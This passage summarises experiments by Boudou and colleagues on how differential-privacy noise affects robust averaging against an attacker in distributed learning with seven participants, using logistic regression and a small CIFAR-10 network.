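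Their experiments used seven participants with 200 examples each, and usually one attacker. They trained logistic regression on synthetic data and handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise levels correspond by their formula to ε from about 30 down to 0.12. For logistic regression, the gap first grew roughly in proportion to the noise and then shrank, as predicted. The CIFAR-10 network, which the theory doesn't cover, followed a similar but less regular pattern.

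A smaller gap at high noise doesn't necessarily mean a better model, since earlier work showed that noise and robust averaging together raise the training loss. Boudou and colleagues also note that practical privacy budgets usually fall in the range where adding noise makes the gap larger.
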